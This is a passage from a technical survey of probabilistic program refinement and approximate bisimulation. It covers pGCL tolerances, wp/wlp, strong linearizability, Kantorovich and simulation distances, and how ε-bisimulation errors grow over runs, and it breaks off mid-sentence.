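The last two columns are identical. A second program then drives the chosen route. It always succeeds on route a, succeeds half the time on b and never succeeds on c. After $P_1$, the robot succeeds with probability ½ whichever way the choice goes. After $P_2$, the demonic choice can select an even chance of b or c, which reduces the probability of success to ½ × ½ + ½ × 0 = ¼. Replacing $P_1$ with $P_2$ therefore halves the whole system's guaranteed probability of success, even though the guaranteed probability of every event in the first component is unchanged.

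The reason is that a list of minimum probabilities doesn't show which minima can occur together. The probability of success equals half the probability of a plus half the probability of "a or b". In $P_1$, the probability of a is lowest when the robot takes b, while the probability of "a or b" is lowest when it chooses evenly between a and c, so no single resolution reaches both minima. The added option of b or c reaches both at once.

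Exact refinement does distinguish the programs. $P_1$ refines $P_2$ because it only removes options, but the expectation with values 1, ½ and 0 proves that $P_2$ does not refine $P_1$. McIver, Morgan and Gonzalia, in *Proofs and refutations for probabilistic refinement*, turn the search for such evidence into a system of linear constraints that a solver can handle. When a refinement fails, the solver can produce a certificate that others can check independently.

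The same problem affects a program logic built on statements such as "with probability at least p, this program takes any state satisfying A to one satisfying B", where the probabilities are multiplied when programs run in sequence. As the table shows, such statements lose information that the next program may need. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) instead uses assertions about whole distributions and requires the postcondition to hold for every distribution that the demonic choices can produce. Its rule for sequences still needs its own soundness proof.

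Analysts can also introduce harmful demonic choices themselves. To make a large program tractable, they often group its states into a few abstract ones and replace unknown details with demonic choice. *An expectation transformer approach to predicate abstraction and data independence* (2010) shows that abstracting each statement separately can make a probability threshold impossible to prove, even if the original program meets it. In one example with two commands in sequence, abstracting each command separately guarantees only a ¼ chance of returning to the initial abstract state, while abstracting the pair as one unit guarantees a higher chance.

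### Relative tolerances for rare events

ε-refinement does compose, but for rare events its bounds may be too weak to use. Suppose a specification limits the probability of a bad event to 10⁻⁶ and the chain has five links, each with an additive tolerance of 10⁻³. The final bound is 10⁻⁶ + 5 × 10⁻³, or about 5 × 10⁻³, which is five thousand times the original limit. If each link may instead raise the probability by at most 10% of its previous value, the final bound is 1.1⁵ × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. To match that with additive tolerances, each link would have to stay within about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

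A multiplicative tolerance makes this precise. Consider programs that terminate with probability 1, and let $u_P(g)$ be the highest average of a non-negative cost $g$ that the demonic choices in P allow. Q stays within a factor λ ≥ 1 of P if

$$u_Q(g) \le \lambda\, u_P(g)$$

for every such cost and every starting state. Taking $g = [\text{collision}]$ gives a bound on collisions. The additive definition needed a limit on the size of $f$, but here both sides scale together.

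The factors multiply along a chain. If Q is within λ of P and R is within μ of Q, then $u_R(g) \le \mu\, u_Q(g) \le \lambda\mu\, u_P(g)$. They also multiply when programs run in sequence. If P′ is within λ of P and Q′ is within μ of Q, then

$$u_{P'}(u_{Q'}(g)) \le u_{P'}(\mu\, u_Q(g)) = \mu\, u_{P'}(u_Q(g)) \le \lambda\mu\, u_P(u_Q(g)).$$

For a probabilistic or demonic choice between two programs, the larger of the two factors applies. A loop that runs its body at most n times stays within $\lambda^n$. If the number of iterations is unlimited, there may be no finite factor. For example, replacing a fair coin with one that continues the loop 55% of the time is a change within a factor of 1.1, but it makes a run of more than 100 iterations about 14,000 times as likely, though still extremely improbable.

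Multiplicative tolerances work well when a disaster requires several faults at once. Suppose a robot collides only if two independent sensors both fail, each with probability 10⁻³, and both sensors are replaced with ones that fail 4% more often. Each sensor's additive tolerance is 4 × 10⁻⁵, so the additive rule bounds the collision probability at about 8 × 10⁻⁵. The multiplicative rule gives 1.04² × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.08 × 10⁻⁶, which is the exact probability.

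Ying's refinement index applies a ratio to the guaranteed averages, but to keep a small probability of harm small, the ratio has to apply to the harm itself. With an index of 0.999, a safety probability can fall from 0.999999 to about 0.999, so the collision probability can rise from 10⁻⁶ to about 10⁻³.

Multiplicative tolerances are useless when a link introduces a kind of failure to which the specification gives probability 0. Every finite factor keeps the bound at 0, so even a hardware fault with probability 10⁻¹² breaks the guarantee. The tolerance can also be too generous for common events, since a factor of 1.1 lets a probability of 0.5 rise by 0.05. One can combine multiplicative and additive tolerances by requiring $u_Q(g) \le \lambda\, u_P(g) + \varepsilon$ for costs between 0 and 1. A first link with (λ, ε) and a second with (μ, η) then give a factor of λμ and an additive part of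 με + η. The second link's factor multiplies the first link's additive error, but the effect is small for factors near 1. If five links each have a factor of 1.1 and an additive part of 10⁻⁹, the additive parts add only about 6 × 10⁻⁹ in total to the bound of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

### Does a run that never ends count as safe?

A program that never stops has no final state, and $wp$ gives it the value 0. In *A new rule for almost-certain termination of probabilistic- and demonic programs* (2016), the probabilities of a loop's final states can therefore add up to less than 1, and the missing amount is the probability that the loop never ends. The weakest liberal pre-expectation, $wlp$, gives endless runs the value 1 instead. It applies to expectations with values between 0 and 1. For a loop, $wlp$ is the greatest solution of the equation whose least solution is $wp$.

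Suppose a robot drives until it reaches the depot or hits something. It arrives safely with probability 0.95, collides with probability 0.01, and circles forever with probability 0.04. Then $wp.P.[\text{safe}] = 0.95$ and $wlp.P.[\text{safe}] = 0.99$. The probability that the robot injures no one is 0.99, because a collision always ends the loop, so an endless run contains none. If the program continued after a collision, an endless run could include any number of injuries and would still count as safe under $wlp$.

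The command abort is a further trap because pGCL uses it both for a program that hangs and for one that may do anything at all. *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL* (Cock, 2012) lists abort and recursion as the only constructs that $wp$ and $wlp$ treat differently. Since $wlp$ gives abort the value 1, an analyst who uses $wlp$ for safety must check that abort stands only for hanging.

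Refinement based on $wlp$ alone would accept a robot that never leaves its charger because its program loops forever. The program's $wlp$ is 1 for every expectation, so it would refine every specification. A useful specification must also require progress. For Las Vegas algorithms, which may run forever but never return a wrong answer, Morgan, McIver and Sanders use $wlp$ to require that every answer be correct and $wp$ to require that the algorithm stop with probability at least p.

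### Refinement can reveal a secret

Some guarantees concern several possible runs at once, and refinement may destroy them even if it preserves every property of a single run. In Cock's example, a hidden variable h contains a secret bit, and a second variable l is visible. The specification sets l to 0 or 1 by demonic choice. Setting l to h is a valid refinement because it resolves that choice in a permitted way, but it reveals the secret.

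Cock wanted to prove limits on attacks that exploit running time. For example, he measured a standard string-comparison routine and found that its response time depends on how many initial characters of a guess match the secret. He defines security as an event in the final state, such as "the attacker's guess is wrong", and uses refinement to preserve that event's minimum probability. In the program above, the minimum probability that l differs from h is already 0, so the weakness is visible before any refinement. If a fair coin flip sets l instead, the minimum probability is ½. Setting l to h then no longer refines the program, because refinement can resolve a demonic choice but can't remove a probabilistic one.

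This protects against a lucky guess, but not against everything an attacker might learn. If there are only two possible secrets, a guess that is always wrong reveals the secret as surely as one that is always right. Cock notes this limitation and argues that it matters little when there are many possible secrets.

A hyperproperty is a property of a whole set of runs rather than of a single run. Attiya and Enea (2019), in *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context*, illustrate the difference with response times. "The average response time within this run is below X" is a property of one run, while "The average response time over all runs is below X" is a hyperproperty. Noninterference, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what ordinary users observe, is also a hyperproperty.

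### Schedulers that exploit an implementation

When several processes share memory, a scheduler decides which of them takes the next step. Designers call the scheduler an adversary because they assume the worst about it, as they do about demonic choice. They usually analyse their algorithms as if each operation on a shared object were atomic, meaning instantaneous. But a software implementation of an operation needs several steps, and other processes can act between them. The usual test is linearizability, which requires that in every run, each operation appears to take effect at one instant between its start and its end. Linearizability preserves safety properties of individual runs, so many designers treated it as sufficient.

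Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011) showed in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation* that linearizability is not sufficient for algorithms that flip coins. In one example, a register holds the value 1. One process writes 2, flips a fair coin to choose 0 or 2, and writes the result. Another process reads the register once, and the scheduler orders the steps to make the value read as low as possible on average. With an atomic register, this average is at least 1, because reading before both writes gives 1, between them gives 2, and after both gives 0 or 2 with equal probability.

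A known linearizable implementation stores the register's value as the position of the first 1 in a row of bits. To write v, a process sets bit v to 1 and then clears the lower bits, working downwards. To read, it searches upwards for the first 1, then checks the lower bits again on the way down and returns the lowest position where it finds a 1. The scheduler lets the reader search up to bit 1 and then pauses it until the writer finishes. If the coin chose 0, the reader finds bit 0 set on its way down and returns 0. If the coin chose 2, bit 0 is still clear and the reader returns 1. The average value returned therefore falls to ½.

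Each of these runs is linearizable, because a read that returns 0 can be placed after both writes and a read that returns 1 can be placed before them. But the read's apparent position depends on a coin flip that happened after the read began. The scheduler didn't need to see the coin, because the same fixed schedule works for both outcomes. The implementation has added an even chance of 0 or 1 to the scheduler's options, much as $P_2$ added options to $P_1$. Here too, the guaranteed probability of every event stays the same (a read of 0 still requires the coin to have chosen 0), and the loss appears only in the average.

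Golab and colleagues propose strong linearizability as the repair, which requires the order assigned to the operations so far to stay fixed as the run continues, with later operations added only at the end. The register does not meet this requirement. Once the writer has stored 2, with the reader paused, the order must either put the read before that write or leave the read for later. Putting the read first is wrong if the coin then gives 0, and leaving it for later is wrong if the coin gives 2.

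Golab and colleagues prove that a strong adversary, which sees each coin flip immediately, gains no extra power when strongly linearizable objects replace atomic ones. In general, no weaker condition guarantees this. Designers can also build strongly linearizable objects from one another and use several in one program. But the result does not extend to a weaker adversary that cannot intervene between a coin flip and the same process's next operation on shared memory. They prove that natural implementations of counters from some common hardware operations always give this adversary extra power. Replacing atomic objects safely is therefore harder when an algorithm relies on the adversary being weak.

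Attiya and Enea extended the repair to security and connected it with refinement. They describe a linearizable stack whose pop operation first records the position of the top, then searches downwards for an item. The scheduler lets two pops record the top, pauses them until another process reads a secret bit, and then chooses which pop finishes first. This makes one of the two visible results always equal the secret. The scheduler can't do this with an atomic stack.

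Attiya and Enea's stronger relation, strong observational refinement, concerns schedulers that leave no choice open within the shared object. For any such scheduler of a program that uses the concrete object, some scheduler of the same kind must produce the same observations with the abstract object. This preserves hyperproperties, including probability distributions. Attiya and Enea prove that the relation holds exactly when there is a forward simulation. A forward simulation matches each step of the concrete object with steps of the abstract one, starting at the beginning of a run and never using information from later in it. The objects in their theorem contain no randomness, since the surrounding program makes the coin flips.

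Exact preservation of this kind may be unavailable. *Impossibility Results for Strong Linearizability* (Attiya, 2025) proves that four or more processes cannot implement a strongly linearizable queue from reads, writes, swaps and similar operations if some operation must always finish while processes keep taking steps. The same operations can implement a queue that is only linearizable. In the proof, three processes each add an item and a fourth removes one. Strong linearizability fixes which item the fourth will receive as soon as any addition is complete, so a single step must decide between two items. But the available operations either commute or overwrite one another, and the processes that have yet to act cannot detect which step came first. Compare-and-swap, a more powerful hardware operation, avoids the problem but needs more resources.

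Designers can also weaken the specification. *Strong Linearizability without Compare&Swap* (2024) gives an algorithm that is linearizable as a queue, but not strongly linearizable. The same algorithm is strongly linearizable as a bag, a collection that returns its items in any order. Attiya and Enea suggest a similar change for snapshots, operations that read several shared values together. Their abstract snapshot takes several instantaneous readings and returns any one of them, so the specification already includes the scheduler's extra choice.

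## Distances between a specification and its implementation

pGCL compares programs by what they guarantee when they stop. But a level crossing or a warehouse controller may run for years, and the specification has to cover everything it does along the way. Computer scientists compare such systems state by state, using a relation called simulation. A state t simulates a state s if t can match every move available in s, and the two states reached are again related in this way. If a specification simulates its implementation, it permits everything the implementation does.

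Simulation either holds or fails, which can hide the size of an error. Fahrenberg (2022), in *A Generic Approach to Quantitative Verification*, gives the example of a crossing whose gates must close 60 seconds before the train arrives. One design guarantees 60 seconds, another 58, and a third only 1. A yes-or-no check rejects the last two, although 58 seconds may be acceptable and 1 second is dangerous. Fahrenberg replaces the verdicts with distances from the specification, which are 0, 2 and 59.

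### Turning the relation into a number

The definition of simulation says that for every move of s there is some matching move of t. To get a number, one replaces "every" with a maximum and "some" with a minimum, and charges a cost for an imperfect match. Suppose each move has a waiting time, x for a move of s and y for a move of t. One of Fahrenberg's distances is then the least solution of

$$d(s,t) = \max_{s \xrightarrow{x} s'} \; \min_{t \xrightarrow{y} t'} \big( |x-y| + \gamma\, d(s',t') \big),$$

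where γ is a discount factor.

For example, suppose a specification allows a robot to wait either 2 or 5 seconds before each move, and the implementation always waits 3. The closest permitted wait is 2 seconds, so each move has an error of 1. With γ = 0.9, the distance satisfies d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10. An implementation that always waits 2 seconds has distance 0.

Besides the sum of the mismatches, Fahrenberg considers the largest single mismatch and the "maximum lead", the furthest that one run gets ahead of the other in total time. Suppose the specified waits are 2, 2 and 2 seconds. Waits of 3, 1 and 3 have a total mismatch of 3, a largest mismatch of 1 and a maximum lead of 1. For waits of 3, 3 and 3, the first two numbers stay the same but the maximum lead is 3. With discounting, each of these distances is at most a constant times any other. Without it, an endless series of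 one-second mismatches has a largest mismatch of 1 and an infinite total, so a bound on one distance may give no bound on another.

### ε-bisimulation

A labelled Markov chain is the usual model of a system that moves at random. Each state has a label describing what an observer can see. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou defined exact bisimulation for such systems. It groups states into classes so that any two states in a class have the same label and the same probability of moving to each class. Changing one probability by a millionth can break the relation.

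Josée Desharnais and her co-authors introduced ε-bisimulation, which tolerates such changes. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, define it as a relation R that relates every state to itself, works in both directions, and meets two conditions whenever it relates s to t. The states must have the same label, and for every set A of states,

$$P(s)(A) \le P(t)(R(A)) + \varepsilon.$$

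Here P(s)(A) is the probability of moving from s into A in one time step, and R(A) is the set of all states related to some state in A. So t has to match this probability up to ε, but it may move to states only approximately the same as those in A.

Suppose a specification sends the robot from its start u into corridor c, from which it reaches the depot with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck. In the implementation, the robot moves from its start v to c or a worse corridor c′ with equal probability, and from c′ it reaches the depot with probability 0.8. Relating c to c′ requires a tolerance ε of at least 0.1, the difference between their probabilities of reaching the depot. Relating u to v requires no more than that, because u always moves to c and v always moves to a state related to c. If ε were smaller than 0.1, c and c′ could not be related. The specification's move to c with probability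 1 would then be matched only by the implementation's move to c with probability ½, which would require ε = 0.5. The smallest possible tolerance is therefore 0.1.

Spork and colleagues also describe the condition by running the two chains side by side. From any related pair of states, one can choose the next two states jointly so that each chain keeps its own transition probabilities and the new states are related with probability at least 1 − ε, which makes ε a tolerance for each time step. With ε = 0, the definition gives exact bisimilarity for chains with countably many states. For uncountable state spaces, *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (2017) notes that an exact bisimulation may fail, for measure-theoretic reasons, to be a 0-bisimulation. *Computing Distances between Probabilistic Automata* (Tracol, Desharnais and Zhioua, 2011) extends the approach to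 probabilistic automata and relaxes one-way simulation as well as bisimulation.

### The behavioural metric

ε-bisimulation applies one tolerance to all related states, however rarely a run visits them. A behavioural metric weights differences between states by the probability of reaching them. It uses the Kantorovich distance, which treats a probability distribution as a pile of sand spread over the states. Given a distance d between states, the Kantorovich distance between two distributions p and q is the cheapest way to turn one pile into the other:

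$$K_d(p,q) = \min_{\omega} \sum_{x,y} \omega(x,y)\, d(x,y).$$

Here ω(x,y) is the amount of probability moved from x to y, and the minimum is over all plans that start with p and end with q. If every two different states are at distance 1, this is the total variation distance.

The behavioural metric is the smallest d that assigns distance 1 to states with different labels and satisfies $d(s,t) = K_d(P(s), P(t))$ for all other pairs. Because d appears on both sides of this equation, one computes it by starting with d = 0 for every pair and applying the rule repeatedly.

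In the corridor example, the depot and the stuck state have different labels, so their distance is 1. Turning c's distribution into that of c′ moves 0.1 of probability over a distance of 1, so d(c,c′) = 0.1. Turning u's distribution into v's moves half of the probability over a distance of 0.1, which gives

$$d(u,v) = 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05.$$

This equals the difference in the probability of reaching the depot, which is 0.9 from u and 0.85 from v. ε-bisimulation gave 0.1 because it does not account for the robot using the worse corridor only half the time.

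The metric can also be much larger than the tolerance. Suppose one robot patrols forever, while another gets stuck with probability 0.001 at each time step. The two patrolling states are 0.001-bisimilar, but their distance satisfies d = 0.999d + 0.001, so d = 1. The distance is this large because the metric covers the whole run, and the second robot is certain to get stuck eventually. Spork and colleagues give three states that are ε-bisimilar to one another for any ε above 0, but reach a goal with probabilities ½, 0 and 1.

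The Kantorovich distance can also be written in a form closer to pGCL, as the largest difference between the averages of any function k on the states under the two distributions, provided that k(x) − k(y) never exceeds d(x,y). pGCL's ε-refinement allows every function with values between 0 and 1, while the Kantorovich distance allows only functions that change little between similar states.

Chatterjee, de Alfaro and colleagues (2008) use this form for a wider class of systems in *Algorithms for Game Metrics*. They report that the distance between two states equals the largest difference in value of any formula in the quantitative μ-calculus, a language that can express probabilities of reaching a goal or staying safe. They also prove that the metric bounds the difference in long-run average reward and in discounted reward, as long as the reward is one of the observed quantities. They multiply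 the discounted total by 1 − γ to make it a weighted average, so the bound for the total is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

### Why refinement needs a hemimetric

Refinement, unlike bisimulation, treats the two systems differently. The robot that always waits 2 seconds makes one of the choices its specification permits, so its distance to the specification is 0. In the other direction, the specification allows a wait of 5 seconds, which the robot can match only with a wait of 2. The waits then differ by 3 seconds at each time step, and the distance is 30. A symmetric distance would have to use one number for both directions, and using the larger would penalise the implementation for making a choice the specification left open.

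Fahrenberg therefore uses hemimetrics. A hemimetric is a function d with non-negative values, possibly infinite, such that

$$d(x,x) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z).$$

A hemimetric is a function d that satisfies d(x, x) = 0, which generalises the fact that every program refines itself, and the triangle inequality, d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z). If d is also symmetric, it is a pseudometric. If in addition only identical objects have distance 0, it is an ordinary metric. The smallest ε for which one pGCL program refines another within ε is a hemimetric.

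Luca de Alfaro and his co-authors developed hemimetrics for games in which two players choose moves and chance decides the next state. Player 1 can represent the system and Player 2 its environment. For a function k on states, let Pre₁(k)(s) be the highest average of k that Player 1 can guarantee after one time step from s. The simulation metric is the least d that satisfies

$$d(s,t) = \max\Big( p(s,t),\; \sup_k \big[\mathrm{Pre}_1(k)(s) - \mathrm{Pre}_1(k)(t)\big] \Big),$$

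where p(s,t) is the largest amount by which any observed quantity in s exceeds its value in t, and k again satisfies k(x) − k(y) ≤ d(x,y). This d measures how much worse off Player 1 can be in t than in s.

In an example from Chatterjee and colleagues, a state s of a Markov chain reaches a target with probability 0.8, and another state t is at simulation distance 0.3 from it, so t reaches the target with probability at least 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The distance sets no upper limit, so t might reach the target with certainty. If Player 2 wants to reach the target, the distance in the opposite direction matters. Chatterjee and colleagues note that the distance from s to t for Player 1 equals the distance from t to s for Player 2.

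### Simulation games with a price for cheating

In *Simulation Distances*, Černý, Henzinger and Radhakrishna measure how often an implementation breaks its specification, for systems without probabilities. They describe simulation as a game in which Player 1 moves through the implementation and Player 2 tries to match each move in the specification. In the ordinary game, Player 2 loses if it cannot match a move. In the quantitative game, Player 2 may cheat by taking an existing transition but printing a different symbol, and receives a penalty for doing so. Player 1 tries to maximize the penalty, and Player 2 tries to minimize it. The correctness distance is the long-run fraction of moves on which Player 2 has to cheat.

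The coverage distance swaps the roles, so the implementation has to match the specification, and the player moving through the implementation may cheat for a penalty. This distance measures how much permitted behaviour the implementation lacks. The two distances are the same hemimetric with its arguments swapped.

A third distance, robustness, measures how often the specification's player has to forbid an unexpected error that the implementation may make, in order to keep the behaviour acceptable. A lower value means a more robust system. The table gives all three distances for a specification that allows the symbols a and b but never more than two b's in a row.

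| Implementation prints | Correctness | Coverage | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything the specification allows | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| only a's | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| a's and b's, never two b's in a row | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| only b's | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| bbba, repeated | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| bbbba, repeated | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 |

The last row has a smaller correctness distance than the row above it, although it has more consecutive b's, because Player 2 needs to cheat only once per repetition and the repetition is longer. The distance depends on how often the implementation violates the specification, but not on how serious each violation is.

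A correctness distance of 0 does not guarantee safety. If a robot collides once and then never errs again, its long-run fraction of errors is 0, so its correctness distance can be 0 even though the specification does not simulate it. Černý and colleagues also define a discounted version, in which the collision would count, but would have less weight the later it happened.

The robustness distance is not a hemimetric, since the specification's distance from itself is 1 in the first row, but it is still useful in practice. Černý and colleagues compute it for three ways of sending data over a noisy channel. The distance is 1 without error correction, 6/7 with a Hamming code that corrects one error in seven bits, and 2/3 with a method that sends every bit three times. In each case, it equals 1 minus the fraction of errors that the method tolerates.

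All three distances satisfy the triangle inequality. For the correctness distance, suppose Player 2 has a good strategy for matching $S_1$ with $S_2$, and another for matching $S_2$ with $S_3$. To match $S_1$ with $S_3$, Player 2 keeps an imaginary copy of $S_2$, uses the first strategy to match each move in $S_1$ with a move in $S_2$, and uses the second to match that move with one in $S_3$. Player 2 needs to cheat in a round only if at least one of the two strategies requires cheating in that round, so the fraction of rounds with cheating is at most the sum of the fractions for the two strategies.

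Černý and colleagues also prove a bound for systems that run in parallel, which takes over the role of monotonicity in exact refinement. If two components move together on the same symbols, then

$$d(S_1 \times S_2,\; T_1 \times T_2) \le d(S_1,T_1) + d(S_2,T_2).$$

If the components take turns and the first moves a fraction α of the time, the long-run average version gives the weighted average $\alpha\, d(S_1,T_1) + (1-\alpha)\, d(S_2,T_2)$. Suppose a robot's navigation system has correctness distance 0.02 and its gripper 0.03. The combined distance is at most 0.05 if they move together, and at most 0.0225 if they take turns and navigation makes three quarters of the moves. A third component that is unchanged adds nothing to the correctness or coverage distance, because its distance from itself is 0.

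Large systems may have too many states to compute the correctness distance directly. Černý and colleagues show how to bound it using smaller models that group states together. A too-permissive model has a transition between two groups if any pair of their states has one, while a too-restrictive model has a transition only if every pair does. Comparing a too-permissive model of the implementation with a too-restrictive model of the specification gives an upper bound on the distance, and the opposite combination gives a lower bound.

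### A distance that multiplies

*A Hemimetric Extension of Simulation for Semi-Markov Decision Processes*, by Pedersen, Bacci and colleagues, defines a distance for timed systems. The distance from s to t is the smallest factor, never below 1, by which t has to speed up to be at least as fast as s. If waits are exponentially distributed and average a quarter of a second for s and half a second for t, the distance from s to t is 2. The distance from t to s is 1, since s is already fast enough.

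These factors multiply along a chain of refinements, as multiplicative tolerances for rare events do. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the logarithm of the distance is an ordinary hemimetric.

Pedersen and colleagues considered a fixed time allowance instead of a factor, but fixed allowances add up when a job has several stages. If each of two stages may run a minute late, the whole job may run two minutes late. A factor does not accumulate this way, so the whole job takes at most 10% longer if each stage does. The distance measured as a factor also does not grow when a system runs in parallel with another, provided that the rule for combining waiting times is monotonic, as the common ones are.

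### Adding tolerances along a chain

For a chain of specifications $S_0, S_1, \dots, S_n$, applying the triangle inequality once for each link after the first gives

$$d(S_0,S_n) \le d(S_0,S_1) + d(S_1,S_2) + \cdots + d(S_{n-1},S_n).$$

Every link has to use the same distance in the same direction. For example, a bound of two seconds on one link cannot be meaningfully added to a bound of 0.01 in probability on the next.

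ε-bisimulation obeys a similar rule. Suppose R relates s to t within ε₁, and R′ relates t to u within ε₂. For any set A,

$$P(s)(A) \le P(t)(R(A)) + \varepsilon_1 \le P(u)(R'(R(A))) + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

The second step applies the matching condition for R′ to the set R(A). The same argument works in reverse, so s and u are bisimilar within ε₁ + ε₂.

The sum of the tolerances can equal the actual difference, as Spork and colleagues show with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, where $s_i$ moves to a state x with probability i/n. Each state is 1/n-bisimilar to the next, so the n tolerances add up to 1. The difference between the two ends is also 1, because $s_0$ never moves to x and $s_n$ always does. If ε-bisimilarity were transitive, as exact refinement is, $s_0$ and $s_n$ would have to be 1/n-bisimilar too.

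Suppose a developer updates the warehouse robot a hundred times, and each update lowers the probability that the robot stops for a person by 0.01. A test that compares each version with the previous one and accepts changes of up to 0.01 would pass every update, even if the probability fell from 1 to 0. Comparing the latest version with the original would reveal the loss. A direct comparison can also give a smaller number than the sum of the differences between successive versions, for instance when one update lowers a probability by 0.01 and the next restores it.

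### Additive tolerances that guarantee little

Additivity is useful only if the tolerance limits how differently two states behave. Spork and colleagues discuss a weaker relation, ε-APB (approximate probabilistic bisimulation with precision ε), whose tolerances also add. ε-APB compares two states' probabilities of moving into a set only if the set is closed, meaning it contains every state related to any of its members.

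This restriction allows a chain of small differences to hide a large one. Take states $u_0, \dots, u_n$, where $u_i$ moves to x with probability i/n and to y otherwise, and relate each state to the next, since their probabilities differ by only 1/n. Any closed set that contains one of these states must then contain all of them. Let s move to $u_0$ and t to $u_n$, each with probability 1. Both enter the closed set $\{u_0, \dots, u_n\}$ with probability 1, so ε-APB can relate s and t for ε = 1/n, even though s always ends in y and t always ends in x.

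Neither s nor t ever reaches the states between $u_0$ and $u_n$. Adding unused states to a model can therefore make two very different systems count as approximately the same. ε-bisimulation avoids this problem because it compares every set of successors. It does not relate s and t for any ε below 1.

ε-APB does preserve some logical statements, such as "the probability of reaching x is at least 0.5", if they are robust. Robust means that in every state of the model, the statement either holds with a margin of ε or fails with a margin of ε. In the example, the unused states have probabilities close to every possible threshold, so the statement about x is not robust.

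### When merging states breaks the sum

To check a large model, analysts often merge similar states into one. Dividing the states into separate groups requires an equivalence relation, which must be transitive, and ε-bisimilarity isn't transitive. Suppose three states reach the depot with probabilities 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, and the tolerance ε is 0.01. An analyst can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three, because the first and third differ by 0.02.

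If an ε-bisimulation must be transitive, the tolerances no longer add. The following example, similar to the one Spork and colleagues use to prove this, has three models with a tolerance of 0.1.

- In model M, the robot goes to corridor $b_1$ or $b_2$ with equal probability, and reaches the depot from either with probability 0.5.
- In model Q, it goes to a single corridor b and reaches the depot from there with probability 0.5.
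- In model N, it goes to corridor a or corridor c with equal probability, and reaches the depot with probability 0.6 from a and 0.4 from c.

M and Q are exactly bisimilar, so the tolerance between them is 0. M and N are equivalent within 0.1, because one can group a with $b_1$ and c with $b_2$. The smallest tolerance that works for Q and N is 0.2, which is more than the sum of the other two tolerances. Q has only one corridor, b, which must be in the same group as both a and c. Transitivity then makes a and c equivalent, and they differ by 0.2. Ordinary ε-bisimulation relates Q and N within 0.1, because it can match b with both a and c without relating a to c.

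Spork and colleagues also define ε-perturbed bisimulation, which relates two models if changes to their transition probabilities can make them exactly bisimilar, where the absolute changes at each state add up to at most ε. This relation has the same problem.

| Relation | Do tolerances add? | Can one merge related states? |
|---|---|---|
| ε-bisimulation | yes | no |
| ε-APB | yes | no |
| transitive ε-bisimulation | no | yes |
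| ε-perturbed bisimulation | no | yes |

The gap between the relations can be large. For every ε above 0 and up to ¼, Spork and colleagues find two models that are ε-bisimilar but that no perturbation of size ¼ can make exactly bisimilar. They also prove that deciding whether two models are related by either of the mergeable relations is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Checking a proposed grouping and computing ordinary ε-bisimilarity both take only polynomial time in the number of states.

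An analyst who merges states in several rounds can add the tolerances of the rounds to bound the distance between the original model and the final one. This works because ε-perturbed bisimilar models are also ε-bisimilar, and ε-bisimulation tolerances add. After rounds with tolerances of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.001, the final model is 0.004-bisimilar to the original, even if no single merge with a tolerance of 0.004 could have produced it.

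## How a small difference grows with the length of a run

ε-bisimulation allows a difference of up to ε at every time step, and these differences can accumulate over a run. If a model is 0.004-bisimilar to the original, the probabilities the two models assign to an event can differ by up to 0.04 over 10 time steps and by up to 0.98 over 1,000.

Both figures come from a bound that Gaoang Bian and Alessandro Abate prove in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*. Take two ε-bisimilar states and any event that depends only on the labels an observer sees during the first k time steps, such as "the robot reaches the depot within k time steps". The probabilities of that event from the two states differ by at most

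$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k,$$

which is never more than kε.

### Two systems side by side

The simplest explanation is a coupling, in which the two systems run side by side and ε-bisimilar states lead to ε-bisimilar states with probability at least 1 − ε at each time step. The two runs are matched as long as their states remain ε-bisimilar, so they stay matched for k time steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Matched runs show the same labels, so an event can happen within k time steps in one run and not in the other only if the runs are no longer matched. The probability of that is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

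No smaller bound holds for every pair of ε-bisimilar states. If one robot patrols forever and another gets stuck with probability ε at each time step, the probability of being stuck after k time steps is 0 for the first robot and 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ for the second.

Bian and Abate also describe the difference as a guessing game. Someone flips a fair coin to choose one of the two systems, and an observer watches it for k time steps and guesses which one it is. If D is the largest difference between the two systems in the probability of any event, an observer using the best strategy is right with probability ½ + D/2. With ε = 0.001, such an observer of the two patrol robots is right 50.05% of the time after one time step and about 82% of the time after 1,000.

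The bound can be much too high for a particular pair of systems. Suppose one robot flips a coin to choose between two depots before it sets off, while another drives for one time step and then flips the coin. If the observer sees only which depot each robot reaches and when, every event has the same probability for both. But the robots are not ε-bisimilar for any ε below ½, because after one time step the first has made its choice and the second has not.

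In Bian and Abate's case study, the bound is about seven times the actual error. They model the weather at a resort, where the probability of rain depends on the previous day's rain and on the humidity, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Dividing the humidity range into 1,000 cells gives an approximate model with ε = 0.001. In this model, the probability of two consecutive rainy days within the next three is 0.365437, and the bound for three time steps guarantees that this is within 0.003 of the exact probability. The exact probability is 0.365845, so the actual error is about 0.0004.

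### Runs with no fixed length

Some requirements set no deadline. For "the robot eventually reaches the depot", k has no limit and the bound rises to 1. The three states that Spork and colleagues describe, which are ε-bisimilar to one another but reach a goal with probabilities ½, 0 and 1, prove that no better bound holds in general. Three versions of a robot in a corridor behave in this way:

- Version A leaves the corridor with probability ε at each time step, and then finds the depot or a dead end with equal probability.
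- Version B never leaves the corridor.
- Version C leaves with probability ε at each time step and always finds the depot.

These robots differ by at most ε in any single time step. Making ε smaller keeps A and C in the corridor for longer, but it does not bring the robots' chances of reaching the depot any closer together.

A useful bound therefore has to take account of how long runs last. Spork and colleagues give one that they credit to earlier work by Sofie Haesaert and others. It requires a special label on every state from which the goal is unreachable, and on no other state. Let N be the number of time steps until a run reaches either the goal or one of these hopeless states. If s and t are ε-bisimilar, then

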